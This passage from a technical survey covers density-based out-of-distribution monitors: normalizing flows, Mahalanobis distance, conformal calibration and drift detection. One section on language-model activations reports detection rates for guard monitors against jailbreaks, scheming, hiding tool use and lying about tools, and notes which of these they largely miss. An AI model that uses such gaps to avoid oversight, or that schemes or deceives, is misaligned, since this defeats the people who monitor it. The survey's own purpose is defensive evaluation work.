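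Their test therefore accepts an input only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are both above their thresholds. To estimate the dimension for a flow, they compute the Jacobian of the map from codes to data and count the singular values above a cutoff. A singular value is the factor by which the map stretches space in one direction. They choose the cutoff so that the counts for training images agree with a simpler estimate based on nearby training images.

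For flows trained on CIFAR-10, the test raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.063 to 0.936, but against CelebA only from 0.391 to 0.655. With SVHN as normal data, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.987, so the test seems to avoid the drops in AUROC seen with the ratio scores.

Part of this advantage comes from how Kamkari and colleagues calculate the AUROC. For each false alarm rate, they take the pair of thresholds that detects the most OOD inputs. Because they could always switch off the dimension threshold, the AUROC can never be lower than for the likelihood alone. An operator without OOD examples has to choose the pair in advance and may do worse.

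The estimate also means something different for a volume-preserving flow. The singular values of the flow's Jacobian have the same product everywhere, so a flow that shrinks some directions must stretch others. The number of large singular values can still vary between inputs, but it no longer indicates how much volume the flow gives to a neighbourhood.

Kamkari and colleagues present their explanation as an alternative to poor model fit. But they also assume that normal and OOD images lie on separate surfaces, so the true density near the OOD images is almost zero. A high model density there is therefore an error, even if the model assigns the region almost no probability. Their explanation describes the form of this error and is to that extent consistent with Zhang and colleagues' account.

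### No score detects every source

Zhang and colleagues prove that every score, even one that uses the true density, fails against some OOD source. They construct this source by making some normal inputs rarer and others with the same score more common, so that the distribution of scores stays exactly the same. Any alarm based on the score then flags inputs from this source at the same rate as normal inputs, so the AUROC is 0.5. The proof requires only that many normal inputs share their score with other inputs.

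Gaussian samples moved onto a diagonal line are an extreme case. A typicality test misses them too, because it depends only on the density. The same construction defeats a test that uses two statistics, such as likelihood and intrinsic dimension, if it preserves their joint distribution. For a volume-preserving flow, the sources that a density-based test misses are those whose codes have the usual lengths but unusual directions.

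The proof does not rule out detecting house numbers among photographs of animals, because the OOD sources it constructs contain only inputs that could also have come from the normal data, in different proportions. But any claim that one score is better than another has to specify the OOD sources, because a score that outperforms another on some sources does worse than it on others.

### Which explanations involve the restriction

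The typicality and coordinate arguments are about the true density, so they would still hold for a perfect model. The entropy argument would hold only if OOD inputs have positive true density, and its limit on average scores applies to all models. In each of these cases, replacing an ideal volume-preserving flow with a perfect model would not change any ranking, because both rank inputs by density in the same order.

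The constant determinant can explain the failures only under the model-error account, which includes Kamkari and colleagues' geometric account. Even under that account, the restriction causes wrong rankings only where a real flow falls short of the ideal one, as it does at bridges between clusters. Unrestricted models also fail on SVHN, so the open question is whether the restriction makes the failure worse. Tests on real photographs cannot answer this because the true density of the photographs is unknown.

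One could answer this by adapting Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which used a large Glow as the true source, and training CV-Glow and an ordinary Glow of the same size on its samples. The large Glow's density is known for every image, so one could count how often each model reverses the true order of two images, both among the samples and between samples and SVHN images. Comparing the counts would show how many errors are associated with the constant determinant.

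## Restricted models fitted to learned features

A monitor can fit its density to the features of a trained network instead of raw pixels. These features are the activations of an inner layer, usually the last before the output. A classifier's output layer is linear, so training pushes the earlier layers to arrange the classes in clusters that flat boundaries can separate, and to drop detail that does not help tell the classes apart. A simple density can fit such clusters much better than photographs. These features also have no spatial layout, so a flow cannot raise its likelihood by predicting each value from its neighbours, as it does on pixels.

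Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a RealNVP with eight coupling layers to image features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Each image was represented by 1,792 features. When the flow was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.060 on pixels to 0.733 on features. For the other five pairings of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN, it was at least 0.9998 on features. The images have only 3,072 values, so the lower dimension is unlikely to explain the gain. However, this detector depends on ImageNet's labels, unlike a flow trained on pixels.

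They also tested two tables of particle physics measurements, HEPMASS with 15 columns and MINIBOONE with 50. Each contains signal events and background events, and they trained on one class and treated the other as OOD. The AUROCs ranged from 0.707 to 0.876. The normal class always scored higher on average, but the two classes' scores overlapped heavily. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) takes as given that reversed rankings are rare in tables.

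### A Gaussian is a linear flow

The simplest density for features is a single Gaussian, with the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the normal data. It is a volume-preserving flow with a linear map,

$$f(x)=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu),\qquad |\det J_f|=(\det\Sigma)^{-1/2}.$$

The map moves the mean to the origin and rescales the data until every direction has variance one. As with any volume-preserving flow on a Gaussian base, the log density is a constant minus half the squared length of $f(x)$. That length is the Mahalanobis distance,

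$$d(x)=\|f(x)\|=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

the distance from the mean in units of the data's own spread. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, uncorrelated with it, has 0.1. An input that is 20 above the mean in the first has $d=2$, while an input that is only 1 above the mean in the second has $d=10$.

Thresholding the Mahalanobis distance is therefore equivalent to thresholding the likelihood of a linear volume-preserving flow. Unlike an ideal volume-preserving flow, a linear one ranks points in the order of their true density only if the contours of that density are ellipsoids with the same centre and shape. For other data, it misses several kinds of out-of-distribution input.

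The region a Gaussian accepts is a solid ellipsoid, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A Gaussian that accepts two clusters therefore also accepts everything between them, whereas a nonlinear flow could narrow the accepted region there to a thin bridge. The ellipsoid is also symmetric about the mean $\mu$, so $\mu+v$ and $\mu-v$ always get the same score, even if normal data lie on only one side of it.

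A covariance matrix captures only linear relations between pairs of features. Let $x_1$ follow a standard Gaussian, and let $x_2$ equal $x_1^2-1$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The two features are uncorrelated and their mean is $(0,0)$. A Gaussian fitted to them gives $(0,0)$ the highest score, although in-distribution inputs with $x_1=0$ have $x_2$ close to $-1$.

The Gaussian is least sensitive in the directions where normal data vary most, and in a classifier's features these often include the directions that separate the classes. Suppose the features have 1,792 dimensions and normal inputs form two equal clusters, centred 10 units either side of the mean, with variance 1 in every direction within each cluster. The overall variance along the line between the centres is then 101. If a new class forms a similar cluster at the midpoint, ten within-cluster standard deviations from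 each of the others, its squared Mahalanobis distances average about 1 less than those of normal inputs. The distances for normal inputs, also squared, have a standard deviation of about 60, so the AUROC is 0.495.

Detectors for classifiers therefore often fit one mean per class and a shared covariance, and score an input by its distance to the nearest mean. This amounts to a linear flow whose base distribution has one mode per class. The shared covariance gives every class the same determinant, so distances to different classes are comparable. In the example, the AUROC rises to about 0.84.

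If normal features follow a single Gaussian in 1,792 dimensions and an OOD input is displaced in only one direction, the displacement must be about 12 standard deviations before a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate catches half of such inputs. The displacement has to be this large because the other 1,791 directions add random variation to the monitor's score. A monitor restricted to 32 directions that include the right one would need just under 5 standard deviations.

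### Lightly trained flows on classifier features

A nonlinear flow can follow curved clusters that a Gaussian cannot. Topology-matching flows apply this idea to an object detector's class scores. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) applies it to the last features of ordinary image classifiers. Cook and colleagues rescaled every feature vector to length one and trained a ten-block Glow on the vectors for one epoch. The table compares the flow's AUROC with that of ReAct, which caps the largest activations and computes a score from the class outputs. ImageNet is the normal data, and the features come from either ResNet-50, a convolutional network, or Swin-T, a transformer.

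| OOD data | Flow, ResNet-50 | ReAct, ResNet-50 | Flow, Swin-T | ReAct, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.982 | 0.904 | 0.929 | 0.855 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.818 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.900 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.786 | 0.944 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.725 | 0.919 | 0.770 | 0.793 |

The flow was clearly better on textures, which look least like ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-50, it was much worse on the other three sets, which contain ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things. The AUROC was 0.961 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

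Fitting the density better did not improve detection. In one run on CIFAR-10 features, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.961 after the first epoch and 0.844 after a thousand. Training raised the density of the SVHN features as well as the normal ones, and the AUROC peaked long before the loss on held-out normal data stopped improving. The best stopping point also depended on the OOD data, so an operator without OOD examples cannot find it. The choice of flow mattered less against SVHN, where RealNVP reached 0.921, Glow 0.970 and a residual flow 0.969. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs from other classes, the residual flow did worst, although Cook and colleagues regard it as an excellent density estimator.

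Rescaling the vectors had a larger effect. Without it, the AUROC for ImageNet against iNaturalist fell from 0.818 to 0.498 with ResNet-50. Cook and colleagues explain that the length of a feature vector mostly reflects the classifier's confidence, so a flow trained on unscaled vectors can assign a low density to a clear picture of a cat because its vector is unusually long. With Swin-T the gains were smaller, and the AUROC on the two scene collections fell slightly.

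Rescaling the feature vectors to length one places them on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume. A sufficiently flexible flow can therefore raise their likelihood without limit by concentrating its density ever more tightly around that surface. This may be one reason why higher likelihood predicts detection performance so poorly here.

Cook and colleagues also repeated the test against Textures with 80 ImageNet classifiers. The AUROC tended to be higher when the features of each class formed tight clusters (correlation 0.72) and lower when the features spread widely over the sphere (correlation −0.68). More accurate classifiers tended to have more widely spread features, so making a classifier more accurate may make its features less suitable for a density monitor.

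### Functions that stay constant on normal data

*Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) uses a volume-preserving network but doesn't treat it as a density. The method looks for invariants, functions that stay nearly constant on normal data, and flags inputs where their values differ. In the curved example above, $x_2-x_1^2+1$ is an invariant because it is always close to zero on normal data.

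Their network alternates rotations with additive coupling layers, so its determinant is one. Training makes the first $K$ of its $D$ outputs, $g_1,\dots,g_K$, as small as possible on the features of normal inputs. The score is

$$s(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{g_k(x)^2}{e_k},$$

where $e_k$ is the average of $g_k^2$ over the training data. An output that hardly varies on normal data has a small $e_k$ and so a large influence. If the functions are linear and $K=D$, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance. In the curved example, one coupling layer can compute the invariant exactly. The point $(0,0)$ then gets a score of $1/0.01=100$, while normal inputs average 1.

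A volume-preserving network avoids the collapse that threatens Deep SVDD, where an ordinary network could reach zero loss by returning zero for every input. If even one output were constant over a region, the network would flatten that region into a set with no volume, but a determinant of one preserves volume.

Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that the network has to learn genuine invariants. The constraint does not quite guarantee this, because the network can still shrink some outputs and stretch others. The map $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(x_1/1000,\,1000\,x_2)$ preserves area and makes the first output nearly constant on any ordinary data set. One additive layer between two rotations can produce this map.

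Two other parts of the method make this trick useless. Dividing by $e_k$ cancels any change in an output's scale. Training also includes a backward loss, which measures how far the result is from the original features when the $K$ outputs are set to zero and the network is run in reverse. With the map above, setting the first output to zero still loses all of $x_1$, so shrinking that output does not change the backward loss.

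Using the network this way avoids part of the learned bias because the score ignores the remaining $D-K$ outputs and so doesn't depend on how normal data spread along them. If $x_1$ in the curved example took values only near −3 and +3, a continuous flow would have to assign some density to the region between the clusters, but $x_2-x_1^2+1$ would be as good an invariant as before.

The score misses any input that satisfies the invariants. The point $(0,-1)$ would then score zero even though it would lie in the empty gap between the clusters. Points on the curve far beyond the data would also score zero. Continuity still limits the shapes that the invariants can describe. With one invariant in the plane, the points that score zero form a bent line that never closes. This line can follow a U-shaped data set, which Doorenbos and colleagues use as their illustration, but not a complete ring.

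They tested the method on features from three depths of a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, in 73 experiments grouped into five tasks. They set $K$ at each depth to the largest number of principal components that together explain less than 5% of the variance. Their final score adds the average distance to the two nearest training inputs.

| Score | Mean AUROC over the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Distance to the two nearest neighbours | 0.862 |
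| Linear invariants (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.865 |
| Nonlinear invariants without the backward loss | 0.869 |
| Nonlinear invariants with the backward loss | 0.872 |
| Nonlinear invariants plus nearest neighbours | 0.879 |

Nonlinearity alone improves on the Mahalanobis distance by only 0.007, half of the total gain. The final score outperformed the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.978 vs. 0.943), but did worse on defects in manufactured objects, where training images are scarce (0.858 vs. 0.913).

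CFlow, which fits flows to the features at each image position, did best on the defects, with an AUROC of 0.957, but its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.066. Flows can therefore still fail at out-of-distribution detection when they are fitted to features instead of pixels.

On six tabular data sets the differences were much larger. The invariants averaged 0.935 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.829. Doorenbos and colleagues infer that the invariants in deep features are already partly linear, which would explain why a Gaussian does so well on those features. The comparison is not entirely clear, because the nearest-neighbour distance alone averaged 0.914 on the tabular data, and they measured the separate contributions only for images. Some of the test sets are also tiny, such as the one for breast cancer, which has 20 cases.

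Another experiment shows which OOD inputs the invariants can detect. Doorenbos and colleagues trained on one CIFAR-10 class, then on progressively more classes. The method became worse at detecting the remaining classes, as it should, because the object's class was no longer constant across the training data. Images from visually different sources remained easy to detect.

### What the features leave out

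If a network gives two inputs the same features, every score computed from those features is the same for both. More generally, let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the feature distributions of normal and OOD inputs. A detector that uses only these features and has a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ catches at most a fraction $\alpha+\delta$ of the OOD inputs, however good the density model is.

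A density of zero remains zero under any invertible change of coordinates. But a network layer is usually not invertible, so it can map an image that the normal source would never produce to the region where the features of normal images are densest.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, base their main objection to feature-based monitors on this loss of information. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. They argue that such a monitor tests whether an input's features are far from the training features, not whether the input comes from another source.

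A network trained on only three classes is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also examined four ImageNet classifiers. For each, they trained a linear classifier on both normal and OOD features, which no real monitor could do, and treated its errors as the minimum for any method using those features. Even this classifier made substantial errors on ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of classes outside ImageNet. The errors fell only slowly with larger models trained on more data. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large model trained on internet images, the shortfall in AUROC was still over 0.05. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, so the true minimum may be lower.

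They also found that, apart from any missing information, some feature directions make detection worse by adding noise, as in the 1,792-dimensional example. When they used OOD examples to choose between 32 and 256 principal components and computed the Mahalanobis distance from those alone, the AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others, so an operator cannot choose them without knowing what OOD inputs to expect.

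In another test, Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to ResNet-50 features and gradually replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Detection steadily improved as the fit to normal data worsened. This result and the effect of longer training in Cook and colleagues' experiments suggest that the quality of the density model often isn't what limits a feature monitor. If so, a more flexible flow would detect little better than a restricted one.

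Li and colleagues conclude that detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on normal classes is misconceived. Their conclusion is too strong for visibly different inputs, since Gaussians and flows on features detect SVHN and textures well. It is more convincing for unfamiliar inputs made of familiar parts. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a truck carrying traffic lights, which can confuse a self-driving car. Trucks and traffic lights are both common in normal data, so the Mahalanobis distance, which mainly measures how unusual a scene looks, may miss the anomaly.

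### Activations of language models

Researchers now fit the same densities to the activations of language models, hoping to detect unusual behaviour as well as unusual inputs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), an early test, uses models that answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. The monitor is a Gaussian fitted to the outputs of simple classifiers at every layer, using only easy questions for Alice. It is then tested on distinguishing hard questions for Bob from hard questions for Alice.

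Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such monitors might just be detecting the name, so they used 16 names for each character and tested with names absent from the monitor's training data. This usually made detection harder, often by a lot. For a Gaussian fitted to the activations, the AUROC averaged 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B.

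Detection varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. It was often nearly perfect on arithmetic. On Llama, the average over all detectors was close to chance for questions about city populations (0.494) and the sentiment of a text (0.528), although the model had learned to behave differently for Bob on both. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

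On Llama, the Gaussian also did slightly worse on questions where Alice and Bob disagree (0.712) than on those where they agree (0.750). An operator cares most about the questions where they disagree, because Bob's rule gets those wrong. The monitor apparently responds more to the change of character than to the error.

Johnston and colleagues tried a normalizing flow on Llama too, and its density had an AUROC of only 0.581. The comparison with the Gaussian is unfair because they trained the flow on the original model's activations instead of on the trusted examples. When they fitted a Gaussian to the flow's outputs on the trusted examples, the AUROC was 0.737, almost the same as without the flow.

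Other ways of scoring the activations made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Gaussian's results correlated at 0.97 with those of a method based on nearby training points. No detector did well where the average activations for Alice and Bob were very close together relative to their spread. As with images, the features seem to limit detection more than the density model does.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested adding a Gaussian to a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. They trained their own guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, so that these would be new to the models. They then fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's final activations on safe conversations and added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the guard's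 score. They chose the multiple without OOD data, by taking the largest one that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught at a 1% false alarm rate, using Gemma 2 9B.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
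| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |

The Gaussian helped on every set, but both monitors missed nearly all of the insecure code and the deception about tools. Feng and colleagues report that the average across familiar and new kinds rose from 38.8% to 44.8%. Over the seven new kinds alone, it rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. In tests with Qwen2.5, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger.

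The activations may explain the misses. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and that several of the new kinds of conversation also lay near it. They suggest that a network can merge distinctions that do not matter in its training data. Li and colleagues make the same objection about images.

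The guard model alone raised no false alarms on harmless conversations in Swahili, but the version with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Gaussian's training data reduced this to 7.6%.

The formula for the distance shows how so few examples can have such an effect. Suppose $n$ of the added inputs share a displacement $v$ from the mean of $N$ normal inputs, where $n$ is much smaller than $N$. Their contribution to the covariance is about $(n/N)\,vv^\top$, and the squared distance of the displacement changes from $q=v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$ to

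$$\frac{q}{1+(n/N)\,q}<\frac Nn .$$

With 40,000 normal conversations and 20 additions, the limit on the squared distance is 2,000, however far away the new inputs were. Feng and colleagues report typical distances between 50 and 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so a displacement of this size no longer stands out clearly.

The same change makes the monitor less sensitive to harmful conversations in Swahili. Feng and colleagues found no drop in average detection after adding the examples, but none of their unsafe test sets is in Swahili, so their tests could not have revealed this loss.

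Other designs differ in what they treat as normal. *Trust The Typical* (2026) fits density models only to measurements of safe prompts and treats harmful prompts as OOD, so it relies on harmful prompts being atypical. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) fits one mean to safe prompts and another to known unsafe ones, with a shared covariance, and flags prompts that are far from both. It therefore treats attacks that resemble known ones as normal, and the guard model has to catch them.

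A monitor can also lose information when it summarises the activations. *AdaptiveGuard* averages the activations over all tokens of a prompt. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that such averages can be identical for normal and OOD texts. For example, a text whose tokens alternate between −1 and +1 in some feature has the same average as one whose tokens are all at 0.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the change in activations from one layer to the next at the last token of the prompt. It reports that the most informative anomalies appear in dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs, which the Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily. But in Li and colleagues' image test, detection improved as they reduced the extra weight on low-variance dimensions. The best weighting therefore depends on what the monitor has to detect.

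The method scores each layer by dividing every dimension by its standard deviation and ignoring correlations between dimensions. This takes less computation than using the full covariance matrix, but it restricts the model further. If two activations have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, an input at $(1,-1)$ has a squared distance of 200 under the full covariance matrix and only 2 when the correlation is ignored.

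## When a density monitor can be relied on in a deployed system

An operator can rely on a density monitor only if it raises false alarms on no more than a stated share of normal inputs and detects most inputs from the OOD sources that matter to her, such as a frozen camera or an attacker's queries. She can keep false alarms within that limit using any score, however biased the model behind it, but she can establish that the monitor detects a given source only by testing it on that source.

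### A guaranteed false alarm rate

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain why a threshold set from calibration scores works even if the model is wrong. They turn the score $s(x)$ into a conformal p-value, which is its rank among the scores of the $n$ calibration inputs $X_1,\dots,X_n$:

$$u(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(X_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

With $n=1{,}000$ calibration inputs, an input that scores below all of them has a p-value of 1/1001. The score of a new normal input is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so an alarm that flags p-values up to $\alpha$ has an average false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. This limit does not depend on how well the model fits the data. A single Gaussian fitted to two distant clusters would meet it while accepting everything between them.

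This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but an operator has only one. The true false alarm rate for a given set follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, the rate is between 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. An operator who wants more certainty can lower the threshold from the tenth lowest score to the sixth lowest, which keeps the true rate below 1% for 93% of sets. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that all thresholds are valid at once with a chosen confidence. For 1,000 inputs and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

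The size of the calibration set also limits how strict an alarm can be. With $n$ calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% alarm needs at least 99 inputs and a 0.001% alarm needs at least 99,999.

The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from an unchanging source meet this condition. Calibrating on training inputs breaks it, because a model usually scores them higher than new normal inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow scored CIFAR-10 training images about 240 bits per image higher than test images, so a threshold set from training scores would cause too many false alarms. Consecutive video frames are also a problem because 1,000 frames from one drive contain far less information than frames from 1,000 drives.

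The limit on the false-alarm rate applies to normal inputs as a whole. Unless the operator calibrates each group separately, the rate can be much higher in one group than in another, as with the two distant clusters of different spread.

### Drift

A likelihood score can be very sensitive to drift because it adds up small changes in thousands of coordinates. Suppose a volume-preserving flow fits images with 3,072 values exactly, and the operator sets the alarm to flag 1% of normal images. The false alarm rate rises to about 12% if the variance of the latent codes then grows by 3%, and falls to about 0.02% if it shrinks by 3%. The operator may not notice a drop in false alarms, although the alarm then misses more OOD inputs.

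*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports monitors losing their calibration after conditions changed on real robots. The researchers monitored robot arms that had learned household tasks from human demonstrations, and set thresholds using successful runs under familiar conditions. They then changed the starting conditions, for example by crumpling the towel the robot had to fold and placing an unfamiliar spatula beside it. Most of the monitors did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better. In simulation, however, the original thresholds still worked after the camera moved up 10 cm mid-task.

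Xu and colleagues note that many of the successful runs under changed conditions were slow or jerky, and suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. Whether an alarm on such a run is false depends on what the operator wants to detect.

A stream of p-values can itself reveal drift. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe a test in which a bettor starts with one unit of wealth. Before each p-value $p$ arrives, she chooses $\varepsilon$ to be −1, 0 or 1, and her wealth is then multiplied by

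$$1+\varepsilon\,(p-\tfrac12).$$

Without drift, p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, so this factor averages one whatever $\varepsilon$ she chooses. If scores start to fall and she bets on small p-values with $\varepsilon=-1$, each p-value of 0.1 multiplies her wealth by 1.4, and fourteen such p-values raise it above 100. Without drift, the chance that her wealth ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$, so a drift alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of going off by mistake, however long it runs.

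Tests of this kind often rank each new score among all scores so far. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that drifted inputs then enter the reference pool and make later drifted inputs look typical. Its method compares every score with a fixed reference set and subtracts a penalty for the error in estimating normal scores from that set. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that exchangeability can also fail when a monitor shares its scores with a model that keeps adapting.

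If the drift is mild and the operator knows its form, she can reweight the calibration data. For example, if the ratio of young adults to other patients doubles at a hospital, she can count each young adult's calibration score twice. Reweighting does not work for patients much older than any in the calibration set, because there are no scores from such patients to reweight. Prinster and colleagues' method raises an alarm in that case, so that the hospital can retrain its model.

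A monitor that uses only the inputs also misses changes in how those inputs relate to the outcome. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a new microbial strain that is especially severe in children. The distribution of patients' ages would stay the same, so the monitor would not detect the change, but a model that predicts sepsis from age would now be wrong.

### Detection needs a list of threats

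Zhang and colleagues used sources that overlap with the normal data to prove that no score detects every OOD source. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can also fail without overlap. The learner is given only normal samples and the set of possible pairs of normal and OOD distributions. If that set includes every non-overlapping pair, no learner can guarantee a low error rate, even if the sample size can vary with the pair. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and points in those gaps could come from either distribution.

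Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. If every OOD input is more than a distance $\tau$ from all possible normal inputs, the learner can safely accept everything within $\tau$ of a normal sample, and with enough samples it will accept nearly all normal inputs. Detection is also learnable if one of the two densities is smooth enough, or if the normal data have a density and fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex region has no gaps or holes, which are the features hardest for a continuous volume-preserving flow to fit.

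Normal data alone cannot show that OOD inputs will lie far from it, so an operator also needs a list of the threats she expects, with examples of each. Hodge and colleagues ask for measurable requirements, such as a stated detection rate at a stated false alarm rate, instead of "a robust OOD detector".

Small tests support only modest claims. If a monitor detects all 20 examples of a threat, the operator can be 95% confident that its true detection rate is above 86%. If it detects all of only 10 examples, that figure drops to 74%.

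Artificial examples may also be easier to detect than real ones. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested a monitor on 230 failures they caused deliberately and 90 that occurred naturally. Using the robot's wrist camera, it detected 98.7% of the deliberate failures and 87.8% of the natural ones.

### Tests before deployment

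A volume-preserving flow can be good enough if the data and threats suit it, and an engineer can check this before deployment.

**The normal data form one connected cluster.** Otherwise the flow builds bridges between clusters. To look for bridges, the engineer takes pairs of normal inputs of different kinds and examines points between them. A straight line in input space can easily miss a thin bridge, so she should also draw a line between the two latent codes and map it back to input space. If the alarm accepts both ends of this path, it also accepts every point along it. She then inspects the inputs along the path or measures their distance to the nearest normal input. If some resemble no normal data, the alarm accepts part of the gap between clusters.

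**The threats lie in the outer tail.** A gap in the normal data that the monitor accepts does little harm if no threat produces inputs there. The engineer can score examples of each threat and alter normal inputs by increasing amounts to see whether the score keeps falling. The tests should include blends of different kinds of normal input. A monitor that detects heavy noise but misses blends is unsuitable if blends are among the threats.

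**Held-out scores have the expected spread.** For a volume-preserving flow, this is the chi-square check, in which the scores should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{D/2}$. *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga, 2026) uses a broader check for flows that model each measurement given the previous ones. It tests whether the latent codes of the training data, minus the predicted mean, follow a standard Gaussian. On single-variable data, all series in a stock data set passed, but only 13% of those in the IOPS data set and none in MITDB did. Running the check on held-out data too would expose overfitting.

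A model that fails this test can still support a good alarm. The ideal flow in the uniform example fails it, yet a calibrated alarm on its scores works perfectly. But the operator should not take the threshold from a model that fails, or compare its density values with another model's. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test does not guarantee detection.

**Simple unfamiliar inputs do not score above normal ones.** The engineer can check this by scoring constant images, blurred photographs and other smooth inputs. If they score unusually high, she can use a two-sided alarm that flags any score below the 0.5th percentile or above the 99.5th percentile of normal scores.

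If normal and OOD scores are Gaussian with equal spread and the AUROC is 0.060, as it is for RealNVP with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, an alarm that flags only low scores catches almost no OOD inputs at a 1% false alarm rate. A two-sided alarm, which splits that 1% equally between high and low scores, catches about 35%. But if the one-sided alarm caught 80% of some low-scoring threat, the two-sided alarm would catch only 72%.

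**A volume-preserving monitor is easier to trust when an affine flow, whose volume change can vary, gives similar results.** To compare them, the engineer trains an affine flow on the same data, calibrates both flows to the same false alarm rate and examines the inputs that only one flags. If the affine flow flags inputs between clusters and the volume-preserving flow accepts them, a bridge is the likely cause. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both flows can make the same mistake, as Glow and CV-Glow did on SVHN.

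If each flow detects threats that the other misses, the operator can run both at a 0.5% false alarm rate and raise an alarm when either flags an input, which keeps the total false alarm rate at or below 1%. Huang and colleagues combined their score with one developed by Xu and colleagues in this way. Detection rose from 46.2% to 64.1% with a fixed camera, but only from 95.6% to 97.2% with the wrist camera. Their two scores use different information, so combining two flows trained on identical inputs may help less.

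### Changing the threshold or the model

Resetting the threshold is enough if the threats still score below normal data and only the level of the normal scores has changed, as often happens after retraining or harmless drift. The operator collects new calibration data, resets the threshold and repeats the threat tests. The tests are needed because a lower threshold also accepts more OOD inputs. She also has to make sure the new calibration data are normal. If 2% of them are OOD and have the lowest scores, a threshold that flags the lowest 1% misses half of such inputs.

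If no threshold separates an important threat from normal data at a tolerable false alarm rate, the operator has to change the model, the score or the features. For a threat that lies on a bridge between clusters, the operator could try a base distribution with several modes, a separate flow for each cluster, or a flow whose volume change can vary. A more flexible flow will probably not help with smooth images that score too high, so the operator needs a different score or different features for them.

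Large or lasting changes in the operating conditions also affect the system the monitor protects. Hodge and colleagues advise updating the training data, the description of the permitted operating conditions and the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe).

### Rare threats and false alarms

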